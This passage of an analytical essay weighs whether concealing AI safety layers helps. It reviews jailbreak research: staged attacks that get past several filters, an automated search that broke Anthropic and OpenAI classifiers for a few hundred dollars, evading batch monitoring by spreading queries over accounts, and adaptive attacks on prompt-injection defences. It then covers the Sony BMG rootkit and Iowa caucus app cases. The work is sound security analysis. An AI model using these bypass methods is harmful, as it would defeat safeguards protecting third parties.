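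The attack with access to the feedback had a success rate 38 percentage points higher than the attack without it, but the two also differed in other ways. Preparing the more successful one took 507 hours on high-end graphics processors, while the other took 15. With similar computing time, the second attack might have done better, in which case hiding the feedback lowers an attacker's success rate by less than 38 points.

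However, the 33% may be too high for an attacker who cannot see which layer acted. To save time, the testers chose the best version of the second attack by checking candidates against individual components of the target, which such an attacker could not do. McKenzie and colleagues think the attacker could compare candidates on the whole pipeline instead, but they did not test this, and it would take more attempts.

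The 71% also came from the best of four versions of the attack, whose results varied considerably. The team says the attack it prepared on the substitute would not work against a filter that reads the answer while the model is still writing it, as Anthropic's does. To measure the effect of concealment cleanly, testers would need to run the same attack with the same budget against the same target, and change only what they can see. Until someone does this, the study supports only the narrower conclusions that visible feedback helps an attacker and that hiding it does not make a layered stack safe.

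The layers provided some protection even against the staged attack. It succeeded less often than the best standard attack did on the same model with no filters, partly because the techniques needed to get past the filters made the model's answers worse.

McKenzie and colleagues also examined products on sale in 2025. According to their paper, the interface for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not, but a user could work this out by comparing its behaviour over several requests. The team reports finding weaknesses in both systems by attacking their components separately. Both companies have since released new models and filters, so these findings may no longer apply.

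### Why the attackers recommend more concealment

Although McKenzie and colleagues break defences for a living, they recommend that developers hide more, and they explain how.

A company can make all refusals read alike by having the protected model write them, even when a classifier made the decision. It can also keep running a request through the remaining stages after an early one flags it, because an attacker could otherwise tell from a quick refusal that the first filter was responsible. This should add little computation. If a service blocks one harmless request in 2,000 and few of its users are attackers, it will seldom run the later stages on a request it has already flagged.

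This kind of secrecy comes close to what Petitcolas asks for, because the company can replace the secret easily. If it finds that response times reveal too much, it can change them without retraining a classifier.

Hiding which layer blocked a request also leaves honest users with less information, so they may keep rewriting a question that the filter will never let through. A company could reduce this problem by telling users how to appeal, without saying which layer blocked the request.

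McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to keep the models they use as filters strictly separate from publicly available ones, so that an attack prepared on a public substitute is less likely to work. This means not releasing a filter or a close relative of it, and not offering it as a separate moderation service that anyone can query. They also suggest training filters on private data, or building them from a model that the company has never published.

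These measures are harder to reconcile with open design, since a company whose filter leaks has to train a replacement that differs enough from the old one. If the leading developers follow this advice and stop releasing good filters, small companies that can't afford to build their own safeguards will have weaker protection. McKenzie and colleagues benefited from such releases themselves, because they built their pipeline from open models.

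They want developers to test a layered system against people who understand its structure and design their attacks to get past several layers, not only against uninformed attackers. A company can follow both recommendations by giving its testers information that it withholds from the public, as OpenAI does with Astra.

### An automated search against deployed classifiers

The STACK experiments left open how long a commercial system would withstand attackers who could see almost nothing of its workings. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, partly answers that question. It describes an automated attack that relied only on whether each input was blocked. The attack found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries, costing about $330, and for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000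 queries, costing about $210.

These prices cover only running the attack. The Institute also spent months on research and development, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the technique even with the Institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop people with less skill, less time and fewer queries, so the result doesn't show that they fail at that task. The Institute withheld the code and some details, and both companies developed specific countermeasures after the Institute told them about the attack.

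Another caveat is that the Institute used test accounts that were exempt from bans. It says repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. The experiment therefore measured how well the classifiers resist a long search without the usual enforcement. The attack's success is strong evidence against relying on a classifier alone, but weaker evidence about the full set of defences.

At the rates the Institute paid, the million tries in the earlier example would cost roughly $260 to $500, which almost any serious attacker could afford. A longer search therefore does little to protect a hidden system unless the company notices the search and interrupts it.

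The company has a chance to detect an attack like this while it is being developed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, UK AISI's paper on the technique, reports that development triggers a relatively large number of flags, although the finished jailbreak is hard to recognise in a single conversation. UK AISI therefore doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough and recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one separately.

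Looking at traffic as a whole can reveal attacks that are hard to spot in any one account. If a filter blocks one harmless request in 2,000, an account with hundreds of blocked requests in a day stands out. But an attacker could spread 660,000 queries over 10,000 accounts and send only 66 from each. Any one of these accounts might look unremarkable, and the company would have to compare them to see that they were all being used on the same problem. Opening so many accounts would take effort, especially if the company checks its customers' identities.

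Batch-level monitoring will sometimes flag innocent users, and the Institute's post does not say how often. For example, a laboratory whose staff all ask about the same pathogen could look like a coordinated attack. To compare accounts, a company also has to keep and analyse a large amount of its customers' traffic, which some customers will object to.

The Institute also recommends layering, so that the defence does not depend on any single component, especially one that attackers can target directly. It found refusal training much easier to bypass than the classifiers, so a model's own refusals would not have stopped an attack that defeated the classifiers. Monitoring across many accounts is a more promising addition because it uses different information from a filter applied to one conversation, and is therefore less likely to miss the same attacks.

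An attacker who prepares on other systems is harder to catch through monitoring. The STACK attack that used a substitute pipeline needed only about 40 requests to the target for each harmful question, which leaves little traffic to examine. Defence against such an attacker depends more on how much the real filters differ from anything the attacker can practise on.

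## What hidden and changing systems cost to evaluation

Anything that makes an attacker search longer usually makes an honest tester search longer too, and a tester who stops too early will report that a weak defence works. Researchers who designed defences for image classifiers made this mistake for years. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who helped expose it, later co-wrote *Position*, which helps explain why the paper insists on adaptive attacks.

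### Defences that only hid the signal

An attack on an image classifier makes it mislabel a picture through changes too small for people to notice. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker adjusts every pixel slightly to increase the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the label changes.

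By 2018, several teams had built classifiers that seemed to resist this method. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed robustness against attackers with white-box access. Seven made the gradient useless but did not remove the small changes that fool the classifier. Some included a step through which nobody could calculate a gradient. Others altered each picture at random, or processed it so many times that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control.

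Athalye and his co-authors approximated the missing gradients and averaged out the random ones, which got them past six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Four of the seven classifiers no longer labelled any attacked picture correctly. A defence that trained the classifier on attacked pictures, without interfering with the gradient, did better, still labelling 47% of attacked pictures correctly.

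The paper also lists signs that a test is too weak. An attacker who may alter a picture without limit can turn it into a different picture, so every classifier should fail. If one doesn't, the attack is flawed. Another sign is that black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, since an attacker who sees everything can do whatever an attacker who sees less can do. Testers need white-box access to make that comparison.

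Researchers responded to the criticism, and by 2020 nearly all papers on new defences included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from leading conferences. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

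The successful attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried. Many defences were complicated combinations of several parts, but often only one or two parts mattered. Tramèr and colleagues identified those parts by reading the paper and source code for each of the thirteen defences. Someone testing a hidden stack has to guess which parts matter.

The designers had overestimated their own work despite its openness, but that openness allowed other people to find the mistakes. In all but one case the designers accepted that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team did not answer.

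### Failures that exist and failures that testers find

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave this problem a precise form. They start with the true adversarial risk of a model *m* with settings θ, which is the average loss when someone replaces each picture *x* with the worst picture *x*′ in a small neighbourhood around it:

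*L*(θ) = average over pictures of [ the largest loss for any *x*′ near *x* ]

The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. If it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, *L* is the share of pictures for which a successful attack exists. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network, because there are far too many altered pictures to try. Testers instead use a particular attacker *f*, who picks one altered picture each time:

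*L̂*(θ, *f*) = average over pictures of [ the loss on the picture that *f* picks ]

The model's obscurity to that attacker is the difference between the two:

obscurity(θ, *f*) = *L*(θ) − *L̂*(θ, *f*)

Suppose successful attacks exist for 95 pictures out of 100 and the attacker finds 25 of them. The tester reports a risk of 25% when the true risk is 95%, and the difference of 70 percentage points is the obscurity. The test can underestimate the risk but never overestimate it, because every failure the attacker finds is real.

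Uesato and colleagues could not measure obscurity directly, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. The table shows how often five defended classifiers gave the right label.

| Defence | Right labels under the original type of attack | Right labels under a stronger attack | Minimum obscurity, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which cleans up the picture first | 75% | Below 10% | 65 |
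| Training on attacked pictures | 47% | Below 47% | Above 0 |
| A step that has no gradient | 15% | 0% | 15 |
| Random alterations | 36% | Below 1% | 35 |
| A filter that removes noise | 75% | 0% | 75 |

Obscurity in this sense differs from a company's secrecy. Researchers had published all five designs, but the attacks in use at the time missed most of the failures. Secrecy can add to the obscurity by depriving testers of information they need for stronger attacks. A tester with a better method can reduce the obscurity, even without inside knowledge.

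Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some efficient attacker can find nearly all its failures. They want developers to aim for this, partly because otherwise, when an attack fails, nobody can tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Developers also benefit directly, because they can train a model on its failures only after finding them.

The idea applies to language models, but the calculation does not, because nobody has exactly defined a harmful answer. A stronger attack can still show that an earlier test underestimated the risk.

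### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations repeated the exercise with language models, retesting twelve published defences (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

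Ten of the twelve tests concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads for its user, such as an email. The other two concerned jailbreaks. The defences fell into four groups:

- Three added instructions to the model's prompt. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against each, although fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of them.
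- Three trained the model on known attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, had a reported rate of 2%, which rose to 96%. The attacks on the other two succeeded every time.
- Four were filters. Three of them let through about 90% or more of the attacks, and the other, PIGuard, let through 71%.
- Two relied on a secret check that attackers were not supposed to know about. The researchers got past both.

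MELON, one of these secret checks, is a rare case where the value of secrecy has been measured. It runs the model again with a harmless substitute task and compares the model's actions in the two runs. On one model, an automated attack that had no knowledge of this design succeeded 76% of the time, and an attack designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore gave some protection, but a tester who didn't know the design would have reported that MELON stopped 24% of attacks, when it stopped only 5% of the informed ones.

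The results for GPT-5 Mini show that a fixed list of attacks can reveal little about defences. The fixed attacks never succeeded against this model, with or without an extra defence, so a developer using that test could not have told whether any of the defences had an effect. An automated search succeeded 75% of the time without an extra defence and between 47% and 81% with one, so some of the defences seem to have helped and others did not.

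Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries each. Participants broke every defence even though the organisers did not tell them which defences were present. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario but the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

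The paper recommends that companies give human testers the details of every defence in the system. It also describes filters as a limited part of a broader strategy, but a useful one because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

These results are a poor guide to how well the largest companies' products resist attack. Only one of the twelve defences, Google's Model Armor, was proprietary, and nobody banned the attackers' accounts. Anthropic's filters have withstood much longer adaptive testing by people, so a low attack success rate can reflect real resistance. Nasr and colleagues also say they did not aim to measure how hard each defence is to break.

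### Counting the attacker's effort

A safeguard that makes an attack a thousand times more expensive may be valuable even if an attacker with enough money always succeeds. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures success against the computing power an attacker uses, counted in arithmetic operations. This revives the work factor that Saltzer and Schroeder discussed. Running a model with *N* learned numbers on a text of *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations, and the total for an attack also includes any helper models and the model that judges the answers.

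They tested ten open models, allowing at most ten steps per attack, and plotted how the share of harmful requests that succeeded varied with the number of operations used. The table gives part of the results for two kinds of attack. One uses ready-made templates and needs only black-box access, while the other uses gradients and needs the model's weights.

| Model | Template attack: success rate | Template attack: trillions of operations to reach 50% success | Gradient attack: success rate | Gradient attack: trillions of operations to reach 50% success |
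|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion learned numbers | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 86% | 21.2 | 36% | Never reached |
| The same model with extra safety training | 83% | 24.5 | 67% | 189.0 |

The template attack succeeds almost as often against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one. But attacking the larger model takes 2.8 times as many operations with templates and 20 times as many with gradients.

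The extra safety training made the template attack slightly harder but nearly doubled the success rate of the gradient attack. A tester limited to black-box access would have seen only the improvement. Defenders of closed systems can answer that an attacker without the weights cannot run the gradient attack on the model either. Such an attacker has to prepare it on another model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared it on a small open model and used it against a larger one, it succeeded only 15% of the time.

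All these attacks took little computing power. One run of the gradient attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. The models were also small, and none of the attacks was adapted to a particular defence. The study's method of reporting robustness is more useful than its evidence about commercial systems. Outsiders would have trouble applying the method to those systems, because the calculation requires the model's size, which companies often keep secret.

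### What testers cannot see from outside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of these limits. With black-box access, testers can try lists of harmful requests, write attacks by hand, run automated searches and reuse attacks prepared on other models. White-box access also lets them follow gradients, examine what happens inside the model and retrain it to see whether dangerous abilities reappear. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers source code, documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests. This information helps testers decide where to look and trace a failure to its cause.

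According to the paper, black-box testers cannot study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. This limitation applies directly to layered safeguards. Suppose a service refuses 98% of a tester's harmful requests. The model may be refusing them itself, or it may be answering almost all of them while a classifier blocks the answers. These cases look identical from outside, but the service would behave very differently in each if the company relaxed the classifier for vetted customers or the classifier stopped working for an hour.

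A developer who knows which questions outsiders will ask can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Testers with access to the training data or the model's internals are more likely to notice this.

Access to the weights may help less with language models than it did with image classifiers. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace one word with another, so gradients are a less reliable guide for text. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive, but argue that white-box methods find different failures, including some that people would be very unlikely to discover by hand.

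For a layered stack, knowing what each part does may matter more than having the weights. When Nasr and colleagues ran automated attacks on the filters, the search received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which commercial chat services do not give outsiders.

Missing information also makes it hard to compare results from different laboratories. Two teams may report different success rates for the same product because they counted partial answers differently, allowed different numbers of attempts or had accounts with different permissions. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable across the twelve defences, because they evaluated each one by the method in its original paper. Readers can allow for differences the teams report, but not for a setting the provider changed without telling either team.

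### Systems that change between tests

To confirm a result, another team needs to test the same system. Most companies let programmers choose a named version of a model and connect to it at a fixed address, called an endpoint. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes rules for businesses that depend on these services, notes that providers can change the model, its safety policies or the machines that run it without changing the endpoint, and that a request that used to work may then be refused.

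*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such changes happen. The researchers sent endpoints the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, so they tested whether the averages from two periods differed by more than chance would explain. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

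The study monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Thirty-four of these affected open models, which many companies run on their own machines. The study therefore shows that a system can change while its name stays the same, but it provides little evidence about the leading developers' closed models. It also does not show that any of the changes affected jailbreaks, and its method could miss a change to a separate classifier that did not alter the model's reply to "x".

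The method needs probabilities that many providers do not reveal. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by looking for inputs whose answers shift noticeably when the model changes slightly, and tests this approach on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. Outsiders can thus detect unannounced changes, although they still won't know what changed.

One reported case shows how badly an undisclosed model change could affect research. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment, unrelated to jailbreaks, on AI agents that adapt to another model's judgements. In May 2026, with a named version of GPT-4o as the judge, the researchers measured an average effect of 1.176. They repeated the experiment in June with the same version name and got exactly zero in all eight runs. They concluded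 that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. That is possible, but eight zeros could also come from a fault in the experiment's own software, although the researchers say they checked the procedure and the endpoint.

Small settings can also change a result while the model stays the same. Many services include the current date in the system prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that replacing it with another plausible date caused up to 32% of reproduced jailbreaks to fail. On Llama 3.1 8B, between 84% and 90% of 472 successful jailbreaks still worked after the change. A laboratory that repeats an attack a month later could therefore see it fail more often and wrongly conclude that the company had fixed the vulnerability.

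Some of the variation is chance. The same paper tested two reasoning models on harmless requests. Whether they answered changed in 10% to 14% of cases when testers changed the date, and in 8% to 9% when they reran the test with the same date. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends a null test for this reason. Before testers compare an old system with a new one, they compare two samples from the same system, and the measured difference should be zero. An outsider can do this only if the system stays unchanged long enough to collect both samples.

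Even when a company announces a new model, tests of its previous model are weak evidence about the new one. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases of models that accept text and images. Attack success rates rose by 8% for the GPT models and 10% for the Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. For the GPT models, text-only attacks became slightly less successful, while attacks that included images became much more successful.

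### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose a laboratory makes 300 attempts to jailbreak a chat service and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that attempts of this kind succeed less than about 1% of the time.

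A true success rate just below 1% still gives an attacker who makes 300 attempts like those tested about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search used roughly 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below one in 660,000, the laboratory would need about two million attempts, all of them failures.

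The 1% figure also depends on assumptions that an outsider often cannot check. The table shows how the upper limit changes if one of them is wrong.

| What really happened | Attempts that count | Upper limit on the success rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 independent attempts on one unchanged system | 300 | 1.0% |
| The company replaced the classifier halfway through | 150 on the new one | 2.0% for the new classifier |
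| The company moved the account to stricter settings after 20 attempts | 20 on the normal settings | 13.9% for a normal account |
| The testers tried ten ideas, and the 30 versions of each idea always fail or succeed together | 10 | 25.9% for ideas of this kind |
| An attacker uses a new kind of attack | 0 | No limit |

A company could remove the uncertainty in the second and third rows by keeping its system fixed, or by telling the laboratory about changes to the classifier and the account. It is up to the testers to solve the problem of ten repeated ideas by trying more varied attacks.

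The 300 failures put no limit on the success rate of a new kind of attack, because the laboratory never sampled that kind. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Testers who know how a classifier works can look for the kinds of attack it is likely to miss, but they can still overlook one, as the designers of the thirteen image defences did with full access to their own systems.

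### Testing the system that people actually use

Companies can reasonably reply to much of this that attackers don't get the weights or the source code either, so a test of the live service measures the risk that people actually face. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box audits reflect how a system behaves in practice and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. A test of the live service can also include the account checks, monitoring and bans that would stop a real attacker, which a laboratory test of a classifier may leave out.

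In Uesato's terms, the company cares about the failures that real attackers find, and failures that nobody finds do no harm. Hiding details protects people if it keeps attackers from finding a weakness for as long as the system is in use. A white-box test would still count that weakness as a failure and so overstate the immediate danger.

The UK AI Security Institute's automated search also supports the reply, since it broke two commercial classifiers without inside knowledge. But an independent laboratory, unlike the Institute, would not be exempt from bans. It might lose its accounts long before it finished, and it would then have measured the company's enforcement without learning how strong the classifiers were.

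Live testing measures how well a service currently withstands the methods that testers know, so it is a sensible way to compare products or check whether a company has fixed a published jailbreak. It works less well for deciding whether to release a model that could help with a biological weapon, because a single success by an unfamiliar method might cause great harm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and examines when auditors need more.

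A laboratory can make up for some of the secrecy by repeating its test often. If it runs the same attacks every week, with a null test to measure chance variation, it can notice when protection gets worse even if the company never publishes a list of versions. But it may not be able to tell whether the company retrained the model, replaced a classifier or started treating the laboratory's account differently.

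## Two failures the critics cite: Sony BMG's copy protection and the Iowa caucus app

In criticising hidden safeguards, *Position* warns that preventing researchers from thoroughly analysing systems "can lead to severe real-world security breaches", and cites three works. One is Swire's paper, which offers a model rather than a case history, so the evidence has to come from the other two. They concern the copy protection that the record company Sony BMG put on music CDs, and an app that the Iowa Democratic Party used to report caucus results in 2020. Either case fully supports the claim only if secrecy hid a flaw that outside analysts would have found in time, and that flaw led to a security breach.

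### What the CDs installed

Sony BMG, then the world's second largest record company, wanted to limit what customers could do with its CDs on their computers. It used two outside products, XCP from First4Internet and MediaMax from SunnComm. Halderman and Felten report in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* that XCP was on more than 4.7 million discs and MediaMax on over 20 million. Both relied on a Windows feature that automatically runs a program from a newly inserted disc. The program installed software that recognised protected discs and distorted the sound for any music player except the one supplied on the disc.

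Users could remove such software if they found it, so XCP also installed a rootkit, a tool that intruders use to hide their presence on a computer. Whenever a program requested a list of files or running programs from Windows, the rootkit left out every item whose name began with a certain prefix. This hid XCP's own components, which used that prefix, from ordinary tools. But it also hid anything else with the prefix, including someone else's malicious software, even from the computer's administrator.

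MediaMax had no rootkit, but it copied almost twelve megabytes of files to the computer before showing its licence agreement, and left them there even if the user declined. Two security consultants, Jesse Burns and Alex Stamos, discovered that any user of the computer could alter these files. Someone with limited rights could therefore plant malicious code, which would probably run with almost complete control of the machine the next time somebody played a protected disc.

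Neither product protected the music well. Users could stop the software from installing by holding down the Shift key while they inserted the disc, or by covering its outer edge with a felt-tip pen.

### Who knew about the rootkit, and when

*The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007) reconstructs what happened next. The Finnish antivirus company F-Secure told Sony BMG about the rootkit on 4 October 2005. Sony BMG said it was working on the problem but took no discernible action. Then Mark Russinovich, a computer engineer, found the rootkit on one of his own machines while testing a detector he had helped to write. He described it on his blog on 31 October, when XCP discs had been on sale for several months. A Sony BMG executive responded by asking why people should care about rootkits when most didn't know what they were.

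Within days, attackers were emailing a program that used the rootkit to hide. Once installed, it let them download, delete and run files on the victim's computer. Halderman and Felten count at least two malicious programs that exploited the rootkit. Mulligan and Perzanowski think the publicity and a quick response from antivirus companies probably discouraged others.

Sony BMG made matters worse when it tried to help customers remove the software. To get the first XCP uninstaller, a customer had to fill in two online forms, install more software and wait several days for each of two emails. After complaints, the company promised simpler uninstallers for both products. But the web-based uninstallers for XCP and MediaMax each left behind a component that any web page could use to download and run a program. The component did not check where the program came from, so customers who had removed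 the copy protection could be in serious danger without knowing it. The first repair for the MediaMax file problem could itself trigger the attack it was meant to prevent.

In mid-November, Sony BMG announced a recall of the XCP discs, about 2.6 million of which were unsold. Returns and manufacturing cost it roughly $6.5 million. It never officially recalled the MediaMax discs, but stopped making them in December. The company spent millions more settling lawsuits, and state attorneys general negotiated the destruction of its remaining MediaMax stock. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, announced in January 2007, required it to offer retailers an incentive to return any discs they still had.

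### How copyright law delayed the researchers

Russinovich was the first to disclose the rootkit publicly, but others had already found problems with Sony BMG's copy protection. Mulligan and Perzanowski blame the delay in disclosure on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law. The Act bans circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, and distributing tools designed for that purpose. Researchers who disabled XCP to study it risked breaking the ban on circumvention. If they then published detailed findings or released a removal tool, they risked a claim under the ban on distribution.

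Halderman and Felten of Princeton were studying Sony BMG's discs in the weeks and months before Russinovich's post, but they had to spend part of that time discussing their legal position with outside lawyers and the university's general counsel. The recording industry had already threatened Felten after his team broke a system for marking digital music, even though the team was responding to a public challenge. SunnComm had threatened Halderman in 2003 over a paper about an earlier version of MediaMax, then backed down after public criticism.

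According to Mulligan and Perzanowski, the legal uncertainty left millions of people at risk for weeks longer than necessary. They advised the two researchers, Mulligan as director of a legal clinic at Berkeley and Perzanowski as a student there, so they know the case at first hand but are not neutral.

They doubted that a claim against the researchers would have succeeded. Some courts required the circumvention to be connected to copyright infringement, which security research does not involve. The Act also protects only technology that "effectively" controls access, and anyone could play these discs on an ordinary CD player or an Apple computer. But even a successful defence is expensive, so researchers can still respond to a weak threat by working on something else. They could not rely on the Act's exemption for security testing, because it may have covered only tests of computers and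 networks, not of protection on a CD.

### What researchers may do now

The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions from the ban on circumvention. After the Sony BMG affair, researchers received one for CDs whose copy protection created security flaws. Mulligan and Perzanowski wanted Congress to create a permanent exemption for researchers that also covered tools for removing harmful software. The current exemption is still temporary and does not cover distributing tools, but it is much broader than the original.

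The current exemption, renewed in October 2024, covers good-faith security research on computer programs in general. Researchers must work on a device they have lawfully acquired or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer running the program. They must also take care to avoid harming the public. The exemption does not protect them against claims under other laws, such as those against computer intrusion.

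These conditions would suit someone studying a music CD on their own computer, but they are much less useful for studying the filters around a chat service. Those filters run on the provider's computers, so the exemption depends on the provider's permission.

In the same proceeding, researchers asked for an exemption that would let them get past protections on generative AI models to study bias and other harmful behaviour, but the Librarian refused. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was valuable, but concluded that the obstacles the researchers described came mainly from providers' own rules and account suspensions, which a copyright exemption cannot remove. The refusal does not make jailbreak research illegal, and it remains doubtful whether typing an unusual request into a chat service counts as circumvention. Whether providers tolerate such research probably matters more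 than copyright law.

### How well the Sony BMG case supports the critics

Secrecy hid the flaw in Sony BMG's copy protection. It was also the flaw itself, since the rootkit was dangerous because it concealed software from the computer's owner. Sony BMG may not have understood what it was selling. Halderman and Felten point out that a small supplier with little reputation to lose will accept security risks that a large record company would reject, and the record company can prevent this only if it knows the technology well. An independent review before release could have protected both Sony BMG and its customers.

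Outside analysts found the rootkit without the source code or Sony BMG's help. They would probably have exposed it earlier if the law had been clearer, although nobody can say by how much. But F-Secure's experience suggests that finding a flaw is not enough. It warned Sony BMG privately almost four weeks before the public found out, and Sony BMG kept selling the discs until well after that. This is a reason to want analysts whom the owner cannot stop from publishing.

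The case was also a security failure, because attackers used the rootkit. But there were few known attacks, and the worst consequences that Mulligan and Perzanowski discuss, such as disruption of financial services or disaster response, were only possibilities. The attacks began after Russinovich published his findings. In Swire's terms, disclosure helped both sides. Attackers learned that they could use the rootkit to hide malicious programs, but the disclosure also led antivirus companies to look for those programs and customers to avoid the discs. One album with XCP fell from 887th to 1,392nd place in Amazon's music chart the day after customer reviews warned about it, and to 25,802nd by the Thanksgiving weekend, when the recall was under way. In physical shops, where buyers were less likely to see the warnings, its sales hardly fell.

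Halderman and Felten's technical work also gives the critics some support. MediaMax recognised protected discs by an inaudible mark in the music, and only the mark's complicated, unpublished design protected it from forgery. Halderman and Felten worked out the design by comparing three releases of the same album, only one of which carried the mark. They describe such obscurity as "tedious rather than impossible to defeat". A digital signature, which relies on a secret key rather than a secret design, would have made the mark unforgeable. Overall, they found that the new products were no harder to defeat than earlier, simpler ones, and that the new products' extra complexity had created more ways to attack them.

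Still, the researchers could examine XCP on their own machines, which outsiders cannot do with a classifier on a provider's server. Both the classifier's secrets and its flaws may therefore last longer. Sony BMG's software also endangered the customers who installed it, whereas a weak filter mostly endangers third parties whom an attacker might harm with the model's help. Those third parties have no copy of the filter to inspect and cannot avoid the risk by not buying the product.

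### What Iowa's Democrats kept secret

The Iowa caucuses are local meetings where party members show which presidential candidate they support. In 2020, the Iowa Democratic Party wanted the volunteers who ran these meetings to send in the results through an app on their own phones. *Position* cites NPR's *Despite Election Security Fears, Iowa Caucuses Will Use New Smartphone App* (14 January 2020) for this case. The state chairman, Troy Price, would not tell NPR who had built the app or how it was protected, and he avoided saying whether any third party had checked it for vulnerabilities. He said the party did not want to give out "information that could be used against us". Iowa's Republicans also planned to use a new app and withheld their supplier's name for similar reasons, according to Cyber Readiness Institute's *Unprecedented cybersecurity measures being taken to safeguard Iowa caucus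 results*.

Doug Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, told NPR that security through obscurity is almost always a mistake. He objected that the secrecy kept the public from judging whether the people building the system were competent. Betsy Cooper of the Aspen Institute suggested that the party compromise by disclosing who had developed the app and how they had tested it, which she thought would not make an attack easier.

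Experts also warned NPR that if the app failed for any reason, it could cause confusion and delay. The party had a telephone hotline as a backup, but Price declined to describe it in detail. He promised "a backup to that backup and a backup to the backup to the backup".

A few days after the caucuses, The Intercept (2020) reported that the office of Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had asked the Democratic National Committee about the app three times without getting an answer. The Department of Homeland Security also offered to help test the app, but the Iowa Democratic Party did not accept, according to The Daily Beast's *Botched Iowa Caucus App Was Vulnerable to Hacking*.

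### What went wrong on the night

The results of the 3 February caucuses were days late. On caucus night, the state party said it had found inconsistencies in three sets of results and was checking them against photographs and paper records. In the same statement, published by Fortune (2020), it said the app had not gone down and there had been no hack or intrusion.

The party later commissioned a review from two lawyers. Campbell and Klinefeldt (2020), in *Internal Review Report for the Iowa Democratic Party 2020 Iowa Caucuses*, found several causes for the delay. They concluded that the app had worked as intended and nobody had hacked it, and they put most of the blame on the national committee. The committee had originally denied any involvement in developing the app, but Klinefeldt said it had been directly involved.

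The review traced part of the trouble to a conversion tool that the national committee demanded a few weeks before the caucuses. The committee feared that the app would miscalculate the results, and it wanted them in a form its own database could use. The tool failed on the night, and the committee then wrongly stopped the state party from publishing its results (Iowa Public Radio, 2020).

The app was also late. The party had planned to give it to volunteers for testing in December but did not release it until 18 January, which left less time for training (The Hill's *Iowa caucus mishap fueled by DNC interference, state missteps* quotes the review). Many results then had to be phoned in, and the backup line could not handle the calls, the Associated Press (2020) reported.

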